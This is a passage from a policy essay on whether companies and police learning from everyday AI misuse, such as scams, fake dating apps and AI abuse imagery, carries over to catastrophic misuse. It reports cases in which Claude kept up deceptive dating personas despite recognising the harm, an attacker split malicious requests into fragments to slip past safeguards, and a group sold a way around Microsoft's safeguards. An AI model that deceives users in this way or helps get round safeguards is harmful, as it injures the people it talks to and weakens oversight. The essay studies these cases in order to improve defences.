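| Severe flood or drought | Everyone sees the damage | Up to billions of euros, and sometimes many lives | Often years or decades |
| Catastrophic AI misuse | Investigators notice the preparations, or the attack succeeds | Possibly thousands or millions of lives | Possibly no second chance |

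AI scams resemble spam and card fraud, so developers can expect to get steadily better at stopping the kinds they see often, and can expect scammers to move to whatever remains unprotected. A filter that misses the first hundred copies of a new scam and stops the next million works well, but missing a single biological attack could be disastrous.

Failed attempts could provide some of the missing feedback. A developer can learn from a blocked request or an abandoned plan without anybody dying, especially if the attacker's project takes months. Flood planners have no equivalent, because they cannot stop a storm while it is forming. But somebody has to recognise the attempt, and F-Secure did not recognise Flame even though it had samples in its archive.

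AI developers also have an advantage over antivirus companies. Stuxnet's makers could test their malware in private on products they had bought, but attackers who want to test a company's AI classifier normally have to send it requests, which the company can record and study. Graham similarly argued that spam filters trained on each user's own mail would be harder to fool because spammers could not test against all of them. AI developers lose this advantage with any safeguard that attackers can download and run themselves.

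Companies that keep records can also search them again when they learn of a new method. F-Secure found its old samples of Flame within days of hearing from Iran, because it now knew what to look for. After discovering one dangerous user, an AI developer could search past conversations in the same way and might find others who are still preparing an attack. The developer would still have to discover the first user, and in Flame's case the first discovery came from a victim.

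## How companies share signs of misuse with each other

Operators split their work among several companies' models and move to another company after a ban, so AI developers often need outside help, as F-Secure did with Flame. The first half of premise 5 is that lessons spread from the firm that learns them to others.

### The fake dating apps

A scam that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 shows why what one company learns about misuse is often not enough. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time.

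About three in four profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow, so that suspicious users could see a real person on video. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins. The studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their matches were human.

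The conversations showed little of this. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character anyway.

The other AI companies probably had even less evidence, since their models did only minor tasks, such as rating faces for attractiveness and checking photos. Apple and Google could inspect the apps, but the studio had prepared for that. The software changed its interface only during app-store review. The studio also used different names in each app's code so that the stores would not link the apps, and it could remotely hide the browser that sent payments to outside processors.

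Anthropic banned the accounts and gave different information to different recipients:

| Recipient | What Anthropic shared |
|---|---|
| The other AI developers | Findings about how the studio used their models |
| Apple and Google | The publisher identities behind the apps, and how the studio evaded review |
| The public | Web domains, a proxy address, a server name, two app packages and ten brand names |

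Anthropic could contact the other developers because it had learned which models the studio used. An operator who kept the work done with each company's models separate would be harder to track, and the rare attacker attempting catastrophic misuse has more reason to do this than a dating studio does.

### What companies can share and how it ages

Companies can share five main kinds of indicator. The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates because they depend on how quickly an operator notices and reacts.

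| Indicator | How long it stays useful | Value against a rare attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Network and web addresses | Days to months | Low, unless the attacker uses a proxy network that others have identified |
| Payment and account details | Until the operator gets a new card or identity | High if a company has already caught this person, otherwise low |
| File fingerprints | Years for a copied image, sometimes hours for malware | Low, because a question can be worded in many ways |
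| Behaviour patterns | Months or years | Moderate for a long automated project, low for a few questions |
| Attack prompts | Until each developer blocks the method | High if the jailbreak is in circulation, none if it is private |

Anthropic observed the dating network's proxy address in April and published it in September, and the studio could have replaced it many times in between. Addresses can also implicate the wrong people. Two of the surveillance operations that Anthropic linked to Chinese police and state security used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which presumably has many harmless customers.

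Account details are easy to replace. Alibaba's fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so knowing one account revealed little about the next. However, some of those accounts carried requests from two other Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Knowing about the proxy network behind such accounts therefore remains useful after any one customer stops using it.

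A file fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. With the simplest kind, changing a single character of a program produces a completely different fingerprint, so the Russian espionage group made the old fingerprints useless when it rebuilt its malware after each detection. Other fingerprints, designed for images, still match after someone resizes or compresses the picture. These stay useful for years because people keep trading the same abuse images.

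Behaviour is harder to change. An Iranian spyware developer split the work into harmless-looking web-design tasks across 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent against the fragments. Another AI company that learns of this method can search its own accounts for related fragments, but it will also find many ordinary web designers.

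Attack prompts are the best signs of misuse to share, because one jailbreak can serve many purposes. A company that receives one can test it on its own model the same day and then retrain its classifier, as in the Rapid Response experiment.

Sharing signs of misuse can matter a great deal once one company has caught a rare attacker. Suppose three developers each have an independent 30% chance of catching the attacker, who moves on after each ban. Without sharing, the chance that all three ban the attacker is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the first company's ban immediately led to bans at the other two, the chance would be 30%. If the attacker's new identity made the shared details useless at both other companies half the time, it would be about 16%.

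That gain comes from catching the rare attacker, not from earlier work on scams. Work on scams may still help indirectly, because companies that regularly exchange tips about them know whom to contact about more serious misuse.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Most tips in published cases pass directly between two companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, runs the main standing channel between AI developers. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

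The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members can share weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as groups seeking unauthorised access to models, and signs that a model has a dangerous ability, for example in biology or hacking. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving detectors, designing tests and training models to close known gaps.

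The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026, the Forum's members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and details of security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use questions about biology and hacking. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share a few jailbreaks a year or thousands.

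The Forum deliberately kept the channel's scope narrow so that specialists receive information they can act on. A romance scam does not clearly fit any of the three categories, but a jailbreak or a network of fraudulent accounts behind the scam does. Members therefore share the parts of minor misuse that are most likely to apply to catastrophic misuse. They can also share what they learn from testing their own models, so much of their knowledge about biological misuse need not come from real incidents.

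The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that channels should favour signal over volume, because important warnings could get lost in a growing mass of technical information (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). This is a problem for the inoculation argument, which relies on minor misuse being plentiful. If members passed on every scam, they would be more likely to miss the one message about a pathogen.

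Companies also publish threat reports, which anyone can read, including attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, about one every two to three months. Defenders can learn attackers' methods from reports published at this pace, but most of the addresses attackers use will be out of date by the time a report appears.

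### Lantern and the fingerprint databases

Companies have a much busier channel for sharing signs of child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched its Lantern programme in 2023. A company that finds abuse on its service can upload a signal, such as an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Other members check whether the signal matches anything on their services and decide what to do. Behavioural signals include repeated unwanted contact with minors and attempts to move a conversation to another platform, according to the Tech Coalition.

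According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions took part in Lantern in 2025. Members shared nearly a million signals that year, bringing the total since launch to more than 2 million. The table compares the resulting actions with those in the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Target of action | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
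| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The total fell by about two thirds even though members were still adding signals at a high rate. Offenders may have moved elsewhere, many signals may have duplicated earlier ones, or companies may have counted differently. Whatever the reason, the number of signals is a poor measure of how much harm a channel prevents.

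Fingerprint databases are older and simpler. Child-protection organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, and companies compare uploads with these lists. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist material. Smaller companies need matching software as well as the lists, and the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* mentions support for sublicensing PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching tool.

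These databases are very good at detecting copies. Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports, for example, came from matches with known images. But a newly generated image has no entry until somebody finds it, and a rare attacker's questions about a pathogen may never appear twice in the same form.

Information about child abuse is also unusually easy to share. Abuse images are illegal in most countries, and a trained reviewer can usually recognise one. A question about how a virus evades the immune system is legal and usually harmless, so a company that receives a warning about one has to take much more of the warning on trust.

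### Information-sharing centres

Banks, power companies and other industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber director. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), an official at the government's cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that talks were continuing, but the official did not know when they would finish.

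Some people in the industry doubt that AI needs its own centre. The information technology sector's ISAC (IT-ISAC) argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. Meserole likewise thinks building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Hersman (2026) instead proposed an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

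The White House set up a different group in July 2026 so that AI developers and operators of essential services can share software flaws that AI has found, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). The group includes developers of open models, although the White House did not name them. Fixing flaws faster would help against all kinds of hackers, but AI companies would not learn from a list of flaws whom other AI companies have banned. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that a White House AI task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

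### Legal limits

When companies share signs of cyber attacks with each other or the government, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from lawsuits and competition-law claims and exempts the information from public-records requests. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that these protections had lapsed twice, once for six weeks and again for a few days around the start of February 2026.

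A temporary measure keeps them in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

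The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads a threat-sharing group of security companies, had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thought it might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Such discouragement matters for AI because several important developers have yet to join a sharing channel.

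The law may also be an imperfect fit for AI misuse. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but would like it to mention threats such as distillation. A stolen access key or a jailbreak used for hacking looks much like an ordinary cyber threat, but someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is not attacking a computer. The law's protection is therefore least clear for the misuse that matters most here.

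Competition law is a problem because AI developers are rivals, and an agreement about which customers to refuse could look like collusion. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on competition and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to agencies voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to file formal reports.

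Privacy rules exist partly to stop one company's mistakes from spreading to others. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If five other companies had copied those bans automatically, each wrongly banned user would have lost access to six services instead of one. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the Lantern programme's effects on human rights, pointed out that Lantern's signals can include a person's name, date of birth and contact details. Members are therefore expected to review a signal by hand and find a violation of their own rules before they act. The review protects innocent users, but it takes time, and some indicators last only days.

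A company sometimes has little evidence of misuse to share. The covert platform that served virologists accessed Claude through a service that did not retain conversations. Anthropic could still trace accounts and networks, but other developers have fewer prompts to study when conversations are not retained.

### Biological secrets and absent developers

Lessons about scams can reach almost anyone. Anthropic could publish the dating apps' names, for example, because doing so gave scammers no new ability. A detailed warning about biological misuse, however, might reveal which experiment is dangerous and how to ask for help with it. Anthropic withheld the biological agents and techniques from its public case studies, and the Frontier Model Forum plans to distribute some tools only through restricted channels because they are too sensitive to release. Lessons about pathogens therefore reach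 only a few large companies and governments.

Developers outside the Forum may need the lessons most. FAR.AI's testers could jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply, and its maker was not one of the Forum's six members in June 2026. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. Until that happens on a large scale, the first half of premise 5 holds mainly among companies that already have strong safeguards.

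Makers of open-weight models can use some shared information to test a model against known jailbreaks before release, and companies that run such models for customers can use it to look for suspicious accounts. But shared indicators don't help against a person who runs the model at home. Meserole warned that distillation makes this problem worse, because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and its makers may then release it publicly.

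## What police and prosecutors learn from AI fraud and abuse cases

Police can search the home of somebody who runs an open-weight model there, even though no AI company can ban that person from using it. According to the second half of premise 5, the state learns from minor misuse, as do other firms. A prosecution can produce a legal precedent, forensic skill with AI material, working contacts at AI companies, a procedure for cross-border cases, or a new statute. Some of these would also help against somebody planning mass murder, while others apply only to the crime that led to them.

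### Precedents and statutes

*United States v. Anderegg* began in October 2023, when Instagram's owner, Meta, told the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Police linked the account to a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop. No AI company could have seen him do this, so the first warning came from the messaging service.

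Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them at home. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The other three charges remain. The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), follows two Supreme Court decisions. A 1969 decision protects people who keep obscene material at home, and a 2002 decision rejected the government's main reasons for banning images that show no real child. Two of the three appeals judges said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court because AI images have become so hard to tell from photographs.

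A precedent can therefore prevent prosecutors from using a particular charge, though they can charge different conduct instead. In Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court rejected a similar constitutional argument from a man convicted of receiving, not just possessing, obscene drawings of children. A man in North Carolina was sentenced to six and a half years for possessing a collection that mixed AI-generated images with other abuse material, according to *Charlotte Man Sentenced To 6 ½ Years*, a notice from the federal prosecutor's office there.

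Danish prosecutors had an easier time. In January 2025, Retten i Randers (2025), a district court, convicted a man who had made more than 36,000 such images with AI and sold access to them by subscription. He argued that the law did not cover images of children who don't exist. The court held that it covers any image that looks like a photograph, because Denmark had extended the law to realistic fictional images in 2003, long before people could generate them at home. It sentenced him to 15 months, 12 of them suspended. In June an appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months in prison, none of it suspended.

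The Take It Down Act filled a different gap in US law in May 2025 by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act may help many victims, but a law about one kind of content transfers to other kinds of misuse about as badly as a classifier trained on that content. Neither the Act nor the rulings on images give the police any new power over somebody who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen.

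### Forensic skill, borders and contacts

The Danish case also shows police learning how AI images are made. One witness for the police had tried to generate pornographic images with a model that had not been trained on any, and the model could not produce them. Another sorted the seized images and set aside the obviously artificial ones, such as those showing people with three or four arms. None of the images matched any that police had registered in earlier cases. He believed all of them were generated, but could not rule out that some showed real people.

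Counting the arms in an image will not expose fakes for long, because image generators keep improving. Data stored with a file can be better evidence. At an American trial that began in June 2026, data from the images showed that the defendant had used an AI image website, and the jury convicted him in about 50 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026). An examiner who can recover a suspect's prompts and models from a laptop could do the same in a weapons case, where the ability to spot fake photographs would be of little use.

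Some of the most transferable police methods, such as undercover work, don't depend on AI and long predate chatbots. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* describes a man who took commissions in online chatrooms for abuse images and made them with AI software. The German news site heise online reported in *England* that an undercover investigator caught him. Police could use the same method against somebody looking for help with an attack.

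In Operation Cumberland, Danish police arrested a man who sold AI-generated child abuse images by subscription, identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries, and alerted the authorities in each. In Australia, a national child-protection centre and local officers investigated two subscribers, and the officers then searched the men's homes and charged them in the last week of February 2025, according to the Australian Federal Police statement *Operation Cumberland* (2025). Across all the countries, police made 25 arrests and seized 173 devices, according to the Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, said a lack of national laws on AI-generated material had made the work "exceptionally challenging" for investigators.

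The seller appears to be the man convicted in Randers. The facts match closely, although the judgments do not mention the operation. If so, police found his images in November 2023, about 15 months before the coordinated arrests. That pace may be acceptable for finding people who bought pictures, but it would be far too slow to stop an attack planned for next month.

Reports move faster through established channels. NCMEC sent New Zealand's customs service reports about a local man in June 2024, and investigators searched his home on 2 July. He was later sentenced to three and a half years in jail for offences that included computer-generated material, according to the New Zealand Customs Service's *Three and a half year jail sentence following Customs investigation*. Companies, NCMEC and foreign investigators had been passing on such reports for years, so nobody had to create a procedure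 or find the right contact.

Fraud investigators have built a similar channel with banks. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how one case helped in another. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri followed instructions in a fake email and sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. Over the year, the FBI used this process against $1.16 billion of attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%.

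The FBI has also worked with Indian police against fraudulent call centres since 2022. Their 13 joint operations in 2025 led to about 175 arrests, out of more than 475 since the work began. The bureau does not say how many of those cases involved AI. The working relationship matters more here than the technology, because American police need Indian police to make arrests in India.

AI companies can also take legal action themselves. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen access keys to reach Microsoft's AI services and sold others a way around the safeguards. Customers used it to make intimate images of celebrities, among other things. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also said it was preparing to refer the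 case to police in the United States and elsewhere. A civil suit can cut off a service quickly, but arresting the people behind it requires the police. The stolen keys are the part of this case most relevant to catastrophic misuse, because the rare attackers who attempt it could use the same market.

### Complaints, losses and reports

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time in the centre's 25 years, as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) noted. The table shows how many complaints mentioned AI.

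| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Fake business emails | 24,768 | 135 | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
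| Threats of violence | 4,826 | 95 | $9.5 million | Under $10,000 |

Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. These figures depend on victims noticing AI, and many surely don't. The FBI argues that many victims miss it because complaints that mentioned AI reported only $632 million of total investment losses, but the share would also be small if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

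The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 and $148 billion to all online scams and crimes, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation probably scaled up the reported losses to allow for victims who never complain. If so, its estimate adds no separate evidence about how often scammers use AI.

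Child-safety reports come from companies instead of victims. Of the 15,079 that Anthropic sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026, only 193, or about one in 78, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a minor. Most of the rest involved copies of known images, which can still identify an offender, but a child in immediate danger is most likely to be in one of the 193.

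Fraud policing depends heavily on complaints. In 2025, the FBI used them to find and warn 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed. A mass-casualty attack that is still being planned has no victims to file complaints. Unless an acquaintance or a supplier becomes suspicious, an AI company may be the first outsider to see a sign of the plan, and the company then has to decide whether to tell the police.

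### When a company tells the police

OpenAI faced that decision eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025, one of its automated systems flagged the future shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from Ann O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, to Canada's AI minister.

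About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed a ChatGPT account linked to a mass shooter in British Columbia, and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. These details come from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, as summarised in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

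On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed eight people and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, Vancouver Sun, 2026). Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account to get around its ban (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, paNOW, 2026). OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed the account.

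OpenAI has since changed its referral rules, which had required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence.

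OpenAI clearly learned from this case, but the case is not an example of inoculation. Eight people died, so the damage was neither limited nor recoverable, and nothing suggests that work on scams would have changed the decision. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which means before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied the newer criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time.

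Whether a report would have prevented the shooting is now a matter for the courts. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented it, according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Police would still have needed grounds to act on conversations that were eight months old by the time of the attack. Outsiders can't judge how strong those grounds were without seeing the conversations. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

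In November, a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories and had engaged in violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is true, the model should have refused, and OpenAI's decision not to call the police was only one of the failures.

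The new rule is better suited to shooters than to weapon makers. It no longer requires a stated plan, but reviewers still look for a risk of imminent violence. Somebody who needs a year to produce a pathogen poses no imminent risk for most of that year, even though that is when the police have time to intervene. Biological cases need a different test, based on what the user is trying to make. Anthropic told governments about the covert platform behind the chikungunya research without waiting for signs of imminent violence.

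### Whether the lessons reach mass-casualty cases

The officers who learn from fraud and abuse cases usually don't investigate planned massacres. Europol's cybercrime centre supported Operation Cumberland, while its counter-terrorism centre supported a different Danish case, in which a court sentenced a man to six years for spreading propaganda and guidance for the extremist network Terrorgram. A Europol specialist testified at that trial, according to *“Terrorgram” network dealt another blow as member sentenced in Denmark* (2026), a bulletin from MCAC, an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland. What one unit learns about AI evidence reaches the other only if someone passes it on.

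Deterrence transfers even less well. Let G be what an offender gains from success, F the cost of punishment to the offender, and p the chance that the police step in first. The expected gain is:

(1 − p) × G − p × F

Suppose a scam would earn $5,000 and the scammer would pay $200,000 to avoid prison. The scam stops being worthwhile once p passes 2.4%. For somebody who expects to die in the attack, F is close to zero, so the expected gain stays positive until p reaches 100%. Harsher sentences make no difference to this person. A higher p still protects the public because the police stop more attacks, but most of the prosecutions described here began after the harm.

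State employees have little to fear either, as long as they stay in their own country. The GTG-1002 hackers' government is unlikely to hand them over. Deterrence may work better on the businesses that help attackers. A reseller of covert accounts, much like a scammer, wants to make money and stay out of prison, and some of its customers may be more dangerous than it knows. But deterring resellers requires cooperation from local police, which the FBI has in India but often lacks elsewhere.

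More reports can also make the serious ones harder to find. Suppose a police unit can examine 1,000 reports a month. Under a strict rule, companies send 500 a month, including two real plots, and the unit finds both. Under a looser rule, they send 10,000, including five real plots. If the unit picks reports at random, it examines a tenth of them and finds, on average, one plot every two months. The looser rule helps only if the unit can sort the reports well enough that the 1,000 it examines include at least three of the five plots.

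The pressure on police is already growing. Complaints to the FBI about threats of violence rose from 1,360 in 2024 to 4,826 in 2025. AI adds to the work in child protection, where Australian police worry that generated images divert investigators from cases involving real children. If companies respond to Tumbler Ridge by reporting every angry conversation, they will protect themselves from lawsuits but leave police to work out which conversations point to a real threat.

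Referral routes and contacts are the most likely to carry over from minor cases to catastrophic ones. The contact that OpenAI promised Canadian police can take a call about a stabbing or a nerve agent, and the officer who receives it can pass it to the right unit. Evidence rules also apply to both kinds of case. In May 2026, American appeals courts disagreed about whether users who accept a company's terms of service thereby consent to certain searches of their files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026). The dispute was about child-abuse images, but its outcome could affect what prosecutors may use from the account of someone building a weapon. The courts could settle it either way, so these cases may leave prosecutors able to use less evidence than before.

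Ordinary complaints sometimes lead investigators to more dangerous people. The FBI used complaints to the same centre that handles romance scams to identify dozens of companies that had unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers. Those workers' wages help pay for the country's weapons programme. More broadly, some applicants for remote jobs use AI to fake their voices in interviews, generally to get into an employer's network. The FBI could make the connection to North Korea because the employers knew enough to complain. A would-be weapon maker who deceives nobody and pays for everything leaves no victim to complain, so the police would depend on an AI company to recognise the danger and call them.

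## What companies gain by stopping visible abuse first

An AI company will notice a user who is trying to make a weapon only if it funds the search for such users. Premise 6 of the inoculation argument is that companies have reason to spend money on this search, not just on stopping common abuse. Critics doubt this because everyday abuse costs a company money now, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

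### The incentive argument

Everyday abuse quickly brings complaints, lawsuits, bad headlines and lost customers. A manager can see what the abuse costs and whether a new safeguard helps. Preventing a catastrophe has no visible result, and if one happens, the company can lose only what it owns, which may be a small fraction of the damage. A company that follows these incentives will tune its safeguards to abuse that is common and embarrassing.

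Suppose a company is worth $100 billion (all figures here are invented). Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses its model to cause $5 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt the company. It could spend $20 million a year to halve either this risk or everyday abuse.

| Yearly average | Everyday abuse | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $200 million | $500 million |
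| Cost to the company | $80 million | $10 million |
| Harm prevented by halving it | $100 million | $250 million |
| Company's saving from halving it | $40 million | $5 million |

The company gains $20 million by working on everyday abuse and loses $15 million by working on catastrophes, although the second programme prevents two and a half times as much harm. Its managers also couldn't learn from experience whether the second programme worked, because the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% without the programme and 99.95% with it.

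The result depends on the company's size. A company worth $1 trillion would save $50 million a year by halving the risk of catastrophe, and both programmes would pay for themselves. But its managers would have to believe an estimate that nobody can check.

### Grok, Character.AI and the FTC

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could use xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that over half the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more.

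The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers and announced that it would block requests for such images in countries where they are illegal. But Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to a Reuters finding cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

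Regulators have moved much more slowly than the press. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open as of its October update, with no finding against X, and the European Commission had not decided its own case by early December.

The scandal partly supports the incentive argument, since X acted within days of a public outcry. But xAI had not prepared for an obvious kind of abuse. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X's yearly risk reports to the EU did not assess Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle attributes the missing guardrails to a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. If permissive image tools attract users, a company may profit from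 visible abuse until someone forces it to act.

We also can't tell much from the size of Grok's team about how its members divided their time between sexual images and, say, biological weapons. Enforcement totals are a poor guide to priorities too, because investigating one virologist may take more work than thousands of automatic bans.

Lawsuits put similar pressure on companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Garcia argued for strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a harmful product even if it was not careless (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI then introduced parental controls and a separate model for under-18s, and later banned minors from open-ended chats, as The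 Verge Today reported. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

These cases do not involve misuse, because the teenagers were not trying to harm anybody else. They matter here because the families knew which chatbot their children had used and could sue its maker. Victims of a biological attack might never learn which model helped the attacker, and its maker might be unable to pay them all. Parental controls would also not stop an adult who wants to make a weapon.

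The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has broadened its inquiries into AI companies beyond children's safety. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

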